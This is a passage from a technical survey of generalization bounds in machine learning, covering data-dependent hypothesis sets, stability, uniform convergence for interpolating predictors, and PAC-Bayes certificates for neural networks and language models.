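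Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give an inaccurate reason for this change. They write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved every uniform bound over a fixed set vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorize noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 theorems concern two-sided bounds on particular constructed problems, and those bounds are vacuous even when every hypothesis in the class has low risk. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, correctly state the result, which is that even the tightest bound over a set that may depend on D, but not on S, can be vacuous.

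### The price of dependence

A small set of networks does not guarantee a good bound when the set depends on the training sample. A set containing only the trained network has almost no capacity, but if that network has memorized random labels, its generalization gap is about 90 percentage points. The usual proof fails because swapping training examples for fresh ones also changes the set. Taking the union of the sets for all samples would repair the proof, but Foster and colleagues point out that this union can be very rich. In the linear example, the union is the class for which uniform convergence fails.

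Dupuis and colleagues keep the individual sets and add a term for their dependence on the sample. They extend PAC-Bayes bounds from distributions over hypotheses to distributions over sets of hypotheses. The prior P is a distribution over sets, fixed before seeing the data. The posterior Q_S describes the random set W that training on S produces. Leroux and colleagues state the theorem as follows. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

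E_W[ sup over w in W of (L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ] ≤ 2E_W[R̂_S(W)] + (KL(Q_S‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ + 9λ/(8n),

where E_W averages over sets drawn from Q_S, and R̂_S is defined here without the absolute value. If training ignores the data, P can equal Q_S and the KL term vanishes. For the best λ, the last two terms add up to 3√((KL(Q_S‖P) + ln(1/δ))/2n). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, they stay below 0.1 only if KL(Q_S‖P) is less than about 108.

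The dependence term largely decides whether the bound is useful, because the capacity term is small for any run of ordinary length. Massart's lemma limits the complexity of any set of T hypotheses on n examples to at most √(2 ln T / n). A run of 5,000 steps on 50,000 examples therefore adds at most 0.037 to the bound, whatever the shape of the trajectory. For a network that reaches a gap of 0.9 on random labels, the dependence term must be at least 0.86.

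Dupuis and colleagues can control this term for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD that adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The noise makes a run on S harder to distinguish from a run that ignores the data. Averaged over the noise, the largest gap in the run is at most of order

√( (1/(nσ²)) Σ ηₖ E‖gₖ‖² ),

where ηₖ is the step size, gₖ is the gradient at step k and σ sets the noise level. Because the bound covers the whole run, it holds even if we decide when to stop by looking at the data. A bound on the final weights alone does not allow that.

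Leroux and colleagues say that nobody knows a usable bound on the dependence term for ordinary SGD or Adam. The term can even be infinite, as in the linear example, where training is deterministic and almost every sample gives a different run. No prior fixed in advance can give positive probability to each of these runs, so KL(Q_S‖P) is infinite, although the true gap stays small throughout training. Many related bounds replace the KL term with a form of mutual information between the sample and the set, but this mutual information is also infinite here.

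### Fractal and topological measures of a run

Much of the research on training runs concerns the capacity term. Umut Şimşekli and colleagues started this work in 2020 by proposing that SGD with a constant step size may keep moving within a set of low fractal dimension. Let N(r) be the number of balls of radius r needed to cover a set of weights. As r shrinks, N(r) grows like 1/r for a smooth curve and 1/r² for a surface. The exponent is the box-counting dimension, which need not be a whole number for a fractal. In a bound that Leroux and colleagues report, the capacity term is about 2√(2 · dimension · ln n / n). For n = 50,000, this is 0.09 if the dimension is 5 and about 42 if it is a million.

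Distance between weights can be misleading, since very different weights may give the same predictions. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) compares weights by their losses on the training examples. To simplify the dependence term, it assumes that removing one example barely changes a covering of the set of weights. This assumption slows the bound's rate to n^(−1/3). Dupuis and colleagues later obtained a rate of n^(−1/2) without it.

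Fractal dimension has a more basic problem. A real run visits finitely many points, and any finite set has dimension zero. Rayna Andreeva and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2024 that apply directly to finite sets:

- The α-weighted lifetime sum connects the points by the shortest possible tree, raises the length of each link to the power α, and adds the results. Tightly clustered weights give a small sum.
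- The positive magnitude estimates how many distinct points the set has at a chosen scale s. For two points a distance r apart it is 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

Lifetime sums can also be used to estimate dimension. If m links of length 1/m cover a line of length 1, the sum of their lengths, each raised to the power α, is m^(1−α), which stays bounded as m grows only if α is at least 1. The persistent-homology dimension is this threshold value of α, here 1. Researchers estimate it from how the sum changes as they sample more points from a training run. Each of these measures appears in its bound alongside a dependence term, and the lifetime sum and magnitude appear only inside a logarithm.

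### Stability instead of a dependence term

Foster and colleagues control the dependence by requiring that similar samples give similar sets. A family of sets is β-stable if, whenever S and S′ differ in one example, every h in H_S has a counterpart h′ in H_S′ whose loss is within β of h's on every possible example.

Distillation, which trains a simple predictor to imitate a complex one, shows how a large set of predictors can be stable. Let H_S contain all the simple predictors within a fixed distance of the complex predictor f_S. If changing one training example moves f_S slightly, we can move every member of H_S by the same amount (assuming the simple class allows it), so the set is stable even if the predictor chosen from it is not.

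With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H_S then satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R◇ + (1 + 2βn) √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

The last term shrinks only if β falls faster than 1/√n. R◇ is a Rademacher complexity in which the coin tosses also choose the training data. Each toss decides whether an example comes from S or from a second sample, and the supremum is over the set produced by the resulting mixture. Computing R◇ directly could require 2ⁿ training runs. Even so, Foster and colleagues consider stability easier to establish than the conditions on luckiness functions.

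Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, avoid the mixtures. They assume that replacing J training examples changes the losses of matching hypotheses by at most Jβ, averaged over the randomness of training. If J divides n, then

E[ sup over w in W_S of (L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ] ≤ 2E[R̂_J(W_S)] + 2Jβ,

where R̂_J is the complexity of the set on J fresh examples. The proof divides the sample into blocks of J examples. It replaces one block with fresh examples and retrains, which costs at most 2Jβ. The new set is independent of the old block, so the usual Rademacher argument works on those J examples. A larger J gives a better average but changes the training data more. Setting J near β^(−2/3) balances the two and gives a bound of order β^(1/3). If β is proportional to 1/n, the bound falls as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the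 usual n^(−1/2), and it holds only on average over samples.

Proven values of β are often too large to be useful. For convex, smooth losses with bounded slope, the proven value for a run of T steps can be of order T²/n, so a run of 500 steps would need far more than 250,000 examples for β to be useful.

The bound is even worse in the linear example. The trained classifier misclassifies the noise-reversed copy of a training example. If we replace the original example and retrain, the copy's score rises from about −28 to about 4 and the classifier gets it right. This changes the loss on the copy from 1 to 0, so β is 1 for the final classifier and the bound is vacuous. The definition requires similar losses on every possible example, including reversed copies that almost never occur as test data.

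### Measurements on trained networks

Most experiments test whether a measure ranks networks by their generalization gap, without computing a bound. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network with 12,960 weights on MNIST, using 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is high when, in most pairs of networks, the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. The persistent-homology dimensions did not track the gap, and the lifetime sums had only a weak positive correlation with it.

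A new measure, the sharpness dimension, did better. It depends on how much one training step stretches or shrinks small differences between weights in each direction. If the logarithms of the stretching factors are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, their running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. The total stays positive for two directions, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. The main bound based on this dimension still contains a mutual-information term.

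Results on larger models were mixed. For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, a persistent-homology dimension did slightly better than the sharpness dimension when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied, but the sharpness dimension did best over all 25 settings. Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on the WikiText-2 text collection with three optimizers. The older measures were informative in some settings, but versions of the sharpness dimension gave the most consistent positive correlations.

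In their 2025 stability paper, Tuci and colleagues went further and estimated a complete bound, which they describe as the first such estimate for the largest gap in a run. They used a vision transformer with 1.2 million weights on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, and GraphSAGE, a graph network with 0.2 million weights, on a version of MNIST that represents digits as graphs. They trained each model to convergence, then trained it for 500 more steps on new data. To estimate β, they replaced 50 examples and repeated the 500 steps. The table gives results in percent for batches of 64. The last column uses the same β but the value of J that minimizes the bound, because their formula for J has a sign error in one exponent.

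| Model | Learning rate | Largest gap measured | Published bound | Bound with the best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁴ | 10.2 | 104 | 68 |
| Vision transformer | 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 | 68 | 53 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 | 76 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 | 48 | 35 |

With the best J, all four bounds are below 100%, but they are seven to ten times the measured gap. They are estimates rather than guarantees, because the theorem requires a limit on the change in loss for every possible example, and the procedure averages the change over at most 500 examples. Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates β. The bounds also cover only the 500 extra steps, which start from an already trained model.

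These numbers don't depend on the shape of the run, because the capacity term uses only the number of steps. In separate runs of 5,000 steps, the lifetime sum grew with the size of the training set before levelling off. Its correlation with the gap was weaker for larger training sets, especially for GraphSAGE.

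## Uniform convergence restricted to predictors that fit the sample

A training run is one source of a set that changes with the sample. A simpler one is the set of all predictors in a class that fit the sample exactly. For linear predictors w·x with weights of length at most B, the quantity to bound is then

sup { L_D(w) : ‖w‖ ≤ B and L_S(w) = 0 }.

A predictor that fits the sample perfectly has zero training error, so its generalization gap equals its risk, and we only need to bound the gap from above. As with training runs, we use each set of predictors only with the sample that produced it, which avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's argument.

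Vapnik and Leslie Valiant used this restriction in the 1980s for problems in which some hypothesis has zero risk. The finite-class bound for hypotheses with no training errors is an example. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) applies the restriction to noisy labels, where a predictor that fits the sample also fits the noise.

### Regression with junk features

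In their problem, each input has a few signal coordinates with variance 1 and a huge number of junk coordinates whose variances add up to λ. All coordinates are independent Gaussians. The label is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and w* is zero on the junk coordinates. The loss is squared error, so no predictor has risk below σ².

For example, suppose there are n = 10,000 examples, the noise variance is 1, and the single signal coordinate has a true coefficient of 1. Suppose also that λ = 100, divided equally among 100 million junk coordinates. The junk part of each input then has a squared length of about 100 and is almost perpendicular to the junk part of every other input.

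This makes noise easy to memorize. If a predictor is off by r on a training example, we can add r/λ times that example's junk part to the weights, which changes the prediction on that example by r and hardly changes predictions on other inputs. This adds r²/λ to the squared length of the weights, so fitting the noise in all 10,000 labels adds about 10,000/100 = 100. The least-norm interpolant therefore has a squared length of about 101, and its risk is about 1.0003. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro show that the interpolant's risk tends to σ² whenever λ/n tends to zero, after the number of junk coordinates has gone to infinity.

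Ordinary uniform convergence cannot explain this, because a ball that contains the least-norm interpolant also contains some very bad predictors. For example, a predictor with a signal coefficient of −6 instead of 1 has a risk of 1 + 7² = 50. Suppose its junk coordinates remove a tenth of its error on each training example. Its squared length is then 36 + 50 = 86, so it is inside the ball, and its empirical risk is 0.9² × 50 = 40.5, which is 9.5 below its risk. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro prove that the largest absolute gap in the ball grows without limit as n/λ grows. They expected the one-sided gap to do the same, and predictors like the one above show how it can, since their gap grows like √(n/λ) with the best choice of coefficient.

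The two-sided bound fails even with a smaller class. If we flip the sign of the junk part of every training input, the least-norm interpolant adds the noise with the wrong sign, so its predictions are off by twice the noise. Its empirical risk on the flipped sample is about 4σ², while its risk is about σ². Every two-sided bound here must therefore be at least the difference, 3σ², for this interpolant and for many other interpolating algorithms. That is too large to show that the risk tends to σ², which would require the bound to tend to σ² as well.

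The restricted supremum behaves much better. A predictor that fits the sample has to use the junk coordinates to remove the whole error of its signal part on every training example. With so few signal coefficients, the average squared error of the signal part is close to the predictor's risk. The repairs therefore add about n × risk / λ to the squared length, which gives

risk ≤ B²λ/n, approximately.

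The predictor with coefficient −6 would need a squared length of about 5,036 to fit the sample. A bad predictor can be short only if it does not fit the sample.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro prove that this estimate is exact in the limit. Among interpolating predictors up to α times as long as the shortest one, the largest risk tends to α²σ². Allowing 10% more length therefore increases the risk by at most 21%. In the numerical case, the worst such predictor has a signal coefficient of 0.53 and a risk of 1.22.

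When α is 1, the set contains only the least-norm interpolant, and the supremum is that predictor's risk. The theorem adds to previous analyses of the least-norm solution by also covering interpolants with larger norms. It shows that a low norm is enough for an interpolant to generalize, whichever algorithm found it. This matters for models other than linear regression, because training them rarely finds the exact minimum-norm solution.

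### A bound for any Gaussian inputs

The estimate suggests a general bound of B²E‖x‖²/n. Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proved a bound of this form in 2010, but with an extra factor of up to 200,000 log³ n, or about 156 million for n = 10,000. Even a factor of 2 would be too much, because the bound would then tend to 2σ² instead of σ².

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, removed the factor for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Σ. Their bound uses the Gaussian width of a set K of weight vectors,

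W(K) = E[ sup over w in K of |w·x| ],

which is the largest output that any predictor in K gives on a fresh input, averaged over inputs. Let r be the largest standard deviation of w·x for w in K, and r* the standard deviation of w*·x. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in K with zero empirical risk satisfies

L_D(w) ≤ ((1 + β)/n) · [ W(K) + (r + r*) √(2 ln(32/δ)) ]²,

where β shrinks as 1/√n. The main term is W(K)²/n.

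The proof turns the n conditions w·xᵢ = yᵢ into a single inequality:

1. Let v = Σ^(1/2)(w − w*). The risk is σ² + ‖v‖², and w fits the sample exactly when Zv = ξ, where Z is an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussians and ξ is the vector of label noise.
2. The largest risk is therefore σ² plus sup over v, inf over μ of [ ‖v‖² + μ·(Zv − ξ) ]. If Zv differs from ξ, some μ makes the bracket as negative as we like, so only interpolating predictors count.
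3. The Gaussian minimax theorem, which Yehoram Gordon proved in 1985, lets us replace the random matrix with two random vectors, G with n coordinates and H with d. The term μ·Zv becomes ‖μ‖(H·v) + ‖v‖(G·μ), and an upper bound on the new problem gives one on the old.
4. In the new problem, the infimum is finite only if the length of ‖v‖G − ξ is at most H·v.
5. G and ξ are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of ‖v‖G − ξ is about n‖v‖² + nσ², which is n times the risk. Hence n · L_D(w) ≤ (H·v)², approximately.
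6. H·v equals (Σ^(1/2)H)·(w − w*), and Σ^(1/2)H has the same distribution as a fresh input. Its largest value over K is close to W(K), apart from a smaller term for w*.

For a ball of radius B, the Gaussian width is at most B√(E‖x‖²), which gives the conjectured bound:

L_D(w) ≤ (1 + γ) B²E‖x‖²/n, where γ tends to zero.

In the numerical case, E‖x‖² is 101, so the main term for the least-norm interpolant is 101 × 101/10,000 = 1.02. For interpolants with norms up to 10% larger, the main term is 1.23 and the true maximum is 1.22.

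With δ = 0.05, the lower-order terms raise the bound from 1.02 to 1.98, even before the factor 1 + β, because the signal coordinate makes r large. Koehler and colleagues therefore allow us to split the covariance. The few directions with large variance then contribute only to β, and we compute W(K), r and r* from the rest, which brings the bracketed term down to 1.01. But β contains a constant that the proof shows only to be at most 66, and with that value the theorem requires about 32,500 examples. The theorem establishes what happens as n grows, but at ordinary sample sizes it guarantees much less than the main term alone would suggest.

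To recover benign overfitting, Koehler and colleagues also bound the length of the least-norm interpolant. If T is the total variance in the weak directions, the length is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Putting this into the norm bound gives

L_D(h_S) ≤ (1 + small terms) · (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))².

The risk tends to σ² if there are few strong directions, T is small compared with n, and the weak directions are numerous enough, as measured by an effective rank. These conditions are slightly more general than those Bartlett and co-workers found in 2020 by analysing the least-norm interpolant directly. The same method works for other norms. For the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights, it gave the first proof that the risk can tend to σ² with noisy labels and Gaussian inputs, although the number of coordinates has to grow faster than exponentially in n.

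### A comparison on random features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, compared the restricted and ordinary suprema in a model closer to a neural network. The model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values while training changes only the output weights. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the labels are a linear function of the input, with or without noise. Their formulas hold in the limit where the number of examples, the number of hidden units and d grow in proportion.

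They took a ball slightly larger than the least-norm interpolant needs. In their plots, its squared radius is 1.5 times the minimum. For very wide networks, they found the following rates as n/d grows:

| Quantity | No label noise | Label noise, with its variance subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the least-norm interpolant | (n/d)^−2 | (n/d)^−1 |
| Largest risk among interpolants in the ball | (n/d)^−1 | constant |
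| Largest gap in the whole ball | (n/d)^−0.5 | (n/d)^0.5 |

Without noise, multiplying the sample size by 16 divides the true risk by 256, the restricted supremum by 16 and the ordinary supremum by 4. With noise, the squared length needed to fit the sample grows in proportion to n, and the ordinary supremum grows with it. The restricted supremum stays bounded, but this does not prove that the excess risk vanishes.

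The choice of ball may be responsible for that. In the junk-features problem, a squared radius 1.5 times the minimum would also leave an excess risk of 0.5σ², however large n is. Koehler and colleagues point this out and leave open whether the excess would vanish in Yang and colleagues' setting if the radius shrank towards the minimum. Yang and colleagues' formulas rest on two unproved assumptions about random matrices, and the rates come from fitting straight lines to the formulas' numerical values.

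### Predictors that fit almost exactly

Training usually stops before the empirical risk is exactly zero, and a bound that covers only exact interpolants does not apply to the result. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extended the Gaussian argument to predictors with any empirical risk. An optimistic rate is a bound on the gap that becomes smaller as the empirical risk falls. Leaving out lower-order terms, theirs is

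L_D(w) ≤ ( √L_S(w) + ‖w‖√(E‖x‖²/n) )²

for all w at once. When L_S(w) = 0, it reduces to the bound for interpolants.

Ordinary uniform convergence failed because the gap between true and empirical risk can grow with the empirical risk. Expanding the square shows that the gap can be as large as the squared second term plus twice the product of the two terms. For the bad predictor with coefficient −6, the bound is (6.36 + 0.93)² = 53, close to the true risk of 50. Its gap of 9.5 comes from its high empirical risk, which the least-norm interpolant does not have.

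The bound also shows that it hardly matters how much of the noise a predictor fits. The table uses the numerical case again, with the correct signal coefficient:

| Share of the noise fitted | Empirical risk | Squared length | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Half | 0.25 | 26 | 1.03 |
| All | 0 | 101 | 1.02 |

The true risk is about 1.00 in every row. As the predictor fits more noise, the first term of the bound falls by about as much as the second rises. *Optimistic Rates* proves that, under the benign-overfitting conditions, the risk tends to σ² for the best-fitting predictor under any length limit of at least ‖w*‖. In a simulation with 600 examples and 12,000 junk coordinates, the bound stayed close to the true risk for every strength of regularization.

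The theory also applies where overfitting is not benign. With half as many coordinates as examples, ordinary least squares cannot fit the sample, and its risk is about 2σ². A version of the bound gives the same value. The bound's error term shrinks only as n^(−1/4), although the risk fluctuates by about n^(−1/2). No uniform argument that uses only the empirical risk can improve on the n^(−1/4) rate. *Near-Interpolators* (2024), which analyses almost-exact fits with random matrix theory, still lists a non-vacuous uniform convergence bound for its setting as an open question.

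### What the bounds need to know about the inputs

Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns bounds on excess risk that depend only on the hypothesis, n and δ. The bound B²E‖x‖²/n also depends on the total variance of the inputs, and the sharper version requires knowing which directions have small variance. The theorem therefore does not cover either bound. Restricting the inputs to Gaussians also avoids the theorem, because it excludes the harmful distribution used in the proof.

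The Gaussian assumption matters more than the total variance. Inputs have nearly the same average squared length under Bartlett and Long's harmful and harmless distributions, so E‖x‖² cannot be used to distinguish them. Koehler and colleagues instead emphasize that the bounds in Bartlett and Long's theorem cannot use the fact that the empirical risk is zero. This matters in the harmful case, where repeated inputs rule out an exact fit.

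The total variance is also easy to estimate. In the numerical case, the average squared length of the 10,000 training inputs would usually be within 0.03 of the true value. Checking that 100 million coordinates are jointly Gaussian is much harder, and the bound can be wrong if they are not. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the signal coordinate x₁ is Gaussian, the junk part is a Gaussian vector multiplied by 1 + |x₁|, and the label is (1 + |x₁|)². The signal and junk coordinates are uncorrelated, but the length of the junk part depends on the signal. The Gaussian formula would give a risk of about 12.9 for the least-norm interpolant, but no linear predictor has a risk below 19.6. A corrected bound holds if we divide each example's loss by (1 + |x₁|)², but that requires knowing how the junk part depends on the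 signal.

### Classification and networks

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, extended the optimistic rate to classification. The label may now be any function of a few directions in the input, plus noise. The proof first bounds the risk under a smoothed loss, the Moreau envelope, which is the smallest value of loss(u, y) + t(u − prediction)² over all u. For the squared error, smoothing just multiplies the loss by t/(1 + t). If C is the complexity term, the resulting bound is

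L_D(w) ≤ (1 + 1/t) L_S(w) + (1 + t) C²/n,

and the best choice of t gives (√L_S(w) + C/√n)². The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score)², has the same property. This loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so a bound on its risk also bounds the error rate.

For Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, the formula comes close to the squared hinge risk it was designed to bound, but that risk gives almost no information about the error rate. If we scale the weights so that the training scores are about 1 instead of 36, the squared length is n/36, and the formula gives (n/36) × 32/n = 0.89. (The theorem does not strictly apply, because the signal takes only two values and so is not Gaussian.) The true squared hinge risk is about 0.79, since new examples score only about 0.11 on this scale. But nearly all those scores are positive, so the error rate is only 0.00004. Zhou and colleagues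 identify settings in which minimizing the squared hinge risk also minimizes the error rate, but a good classifier can still have a large squared hinge risk.

The 2023 paper replaced the smoothing argument with a simpler condition, that the square root of the loss changes at a limited rate as the prediction changes. The result then also covers problems such as recovering a signal from measurements without their signs, and two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden units share a weight vector w and differ only in their thresholds bᵢ and output weights aᵢ. If the units are numbered in order of increasing threshold, the complexity is proportional to ‖w‖ times the largest value of |a₁ + … + aⱼ| over all j. The bound holds even when training adjusts both layers.

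Such a network still depends on its input only through the single number w·x. General two-layer networks and classifiers with more than two classes combine several such numbers, and the version of the Gaussian minimax theorem used in these proofs does not cover those cases. Zhou and colleagues found in simulations that the bounds seem to hold for many non-Gaussian inputs, but did not prove it. Ebtekar, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) count the random-feature comparison among the "positive indications" that uniform convergence might explain why practical networks avoid overfitting, but consider the question unsettled.

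## PAC-Bayes bounds whose prior is learned from part of the sample

The bounds for interpolating predictors require Gaussian or similar inputs and apply only to very simple networks. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any data distribution, and researchers have evaluated them on networks with millions of weights. The resulting bounds on the error first fell below 100% for such networks in 2017. They later came close to the test error, mainly because researchers used part of the training sample to choose the prior.

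### The bound and its terms

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized predictor, which draws new weights from the posterior Q for every prediction. Its risk L_D(Q) and empirical risk L_S(Q) are the averages of L_D(h) and L_S(h) over hypotheses h drawn from Q. The posterior Q need not be derived from the prior P by Bayes' rule.

Take any prior P fixed before seeing S, losses between 0 and 1, and n at least 8. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies a slightly sharper inequality than the one Nagarajan and Kolter used:

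kl(L_S(Q) ‖ L_D(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

On the left side, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero when the two error rates are equal. The bound on the risk is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. If the empirical risk is zero and the right side is c, the bound is 1 − e^(−c), which is 4.9% for c = 0.05 and 63% for c = 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every coordinate, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If σ = 0.03 and the centres are 3 apart, the divergence is 5,000. A larger σ would reduce the divergence, but the extra noise in the weights may cause more errors.

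The proof has four steps:

1. For one fixed h, the average of exp(n · kl(L_S(h)‖L_D(h))) over samples is at most 2√n.
2. P does not depend on S, so averaging over h drawn from P as well leaves the limit at 2√n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the average over P on the actual sample is at most 2√n/δ.
3. For any function f, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over P. We apply this with f equal to n times kl.
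4. Because kl is convex, its value at the average error rates is at most its average value.

Only the second step needs P to be independent of the sample. We can therefore split S into S₁ and S₂, train the prior on S₁, and apply the theorem to the n₂ examples in S₂. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound:

kl(L_S₂(Q) ‖ L_D(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P_S₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂.

Q may still depend on all of S. The sample now affects the bound through the prior as well as through Q, so two samples that produce the same Q but different priors can have very different bounds.

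### One network with two priors

Learning the prior from part of the sample can have a very large effect. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained a four-layer convolutional network on the 60,000 training images of MNIST by minimizing a smooth version of the bound. They centred the prior on random initial weights in one run, and in another they centred it on weights trained on half of the images and evaluated the bound on the other half.

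| | Random prior | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to evaluate the bound | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| KL(Q‖P)/n | 0.1039 | 0.0001 |
| Empirical error of Q | 5.35% | 1.27% |
| Published bound on the error of Q | 21.65% | 1.55% |
| Test error of Q | 5.13% | 1.04% |
| Test error of the network at the prior's centre | 94.78% | 1.04% |

With the random prior, KL(Q‖P) is about 6,200. The logarithm adds only 0.0002 to the right side, so nearly all of the difference between 5.35% and 21.65% comes from the distance between Q and P. The random prior also makes the predictor worse, because minimizing the bound keeps Q close to a network that gets almost every digit wrong.

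Q hardly has to differ from the learned prior. The formula then gives about 1.6%, slightly above the published 1.55%. The two figures match only if n is the full 60,000.

### Results on image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than examples. They split the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They centred the prior on the random initial weights and chose its variance from a grid, using a union bound to allow for the choice. Starting from the weights that SGD had found, they adjusted the centre of Q and the variance of each weight to minimize the bound.

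For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144 and the bound was 16.1%. The randomized network got 3.4% of test images wrong, compared with 1.8% for the original. Bounds for the larger networks went up to 22.3%. On random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

Dziugaite and Roy hypothesized that SGD finds weights surrounded by a large region of weights that are nearly as good, and their results fit this hypothesis. On true labels, the original weights stayed well inside the region that Q covered, while on random labels the optimization moved Q a long way.

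In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) kept Q centred at the weights that SGD found and trained the prior on the examples that SGD processed first. Their best bound on the ten-class version of MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best bound published before. The bound became looser when they trained the main network to a lower training error. They suggest that the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

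They also trained networks by minimizing the bound itself, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did. The table compares the bounds for randomized networks with those networks' test errors.

| Source | Data and network | Centre of the prior | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Two-class MNIST, one hidden layer of 600 units | Initial weights | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20-layer residual network | Weights trained on part of the data | about 23% | about 20% |
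| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, 4-layer convolutional network | Weights trained on 50% of the data | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 15-layer convolutional network | Weights trained on 70% of the data | 16.7% | 14.8% |

In the last row, dividing by the 15,000 evaluation images instead of the full training set would raise the bound by half a point to one point.

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives new closed-form bounds, but still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. Another limitation is that all four bounds in the table apply to randomized networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) is one attempt to bound the trained network itself.

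### Compressed networks and language models

Compression provides a prior that needs no training data. The prior comes from a code, chosen before seeing the sample, that describes networks in bits. A network with an ℓ-bit description gets prior probability 2^(−ℓ). If Q always returns that network, the bound applies to a deterministic network, and KL(Q‖P) is ℓ ln 2, so a shorter description tightens the bound. Wenda Zhou and co-workers obtained the 46% bound on MNIST this way in 2019, after pruning most of the network's weights.

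Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended this approach to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a model with the 124-million-weight architecture of GPT-2 on web text, but restricted the changes in its weights so that they could be described briefly. The main loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word) using the model's predictions. This number can be arbitrarily large, so they limited it by mixing the predictions with uniform guesses. The bound applies to the loss of this compressed, smoothed model on new documents, and each training document counts as one example.

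A follow-up by the same group, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts tokens instead of documents. Suppose a model compresses to one megabyte and the training set has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. The penalty √(ℓ ln 2 / 2n), which multiplies the range of the loss, is 0.53 if n counts documents and 0.017 if it counts tokens. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses a martingale argument, which compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it.

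This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights, after rounding the weights to fewer bits. But these bounds limit a different quantity, the expected loss if each next token were redrawn after the same training text. They do not cover the loss on new documents. This resembles the fixed-design problem, where only the labels are new.

### How probable the labels are under random weights

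The marginal-likelihood bound in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* depends on the sample without splitting it. Let P be the distribution over functions that a network computes when its weights are random. Let C(S) be the set of functions that fit every training label, so P(C(S)) is the probability that a randomly initialized network already labels the whole sample correctly. Take Q to be the Bayesian posterior, which here is P restricted to C(S) and rescaled. Every function in C(S) is then 1/P(C(S)) times as probable under Q as under P, so

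KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(C(S))).

The empirical risk is zero, and the left side of the PAC-Bayes bound becomes −ln(1 − risk). Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version for a single function h drawn from Q. For two-class problems without label noise, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, at least a fraction 1 − γ of the draws satisfy

−ln(1 − L_D(h)) < (ln(1/P(C(S))) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1).

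If n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.05 and random weights produce the correct labels with probability P(C(S)) = e^(−1000), the bound is 9.7%. For coin-flip labels, P(C(S)) is typically no larger than 2^(−10,000), since the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to 1. The bound is then about 50% or more, which is right because no classifier can predict coin flips better than chance.

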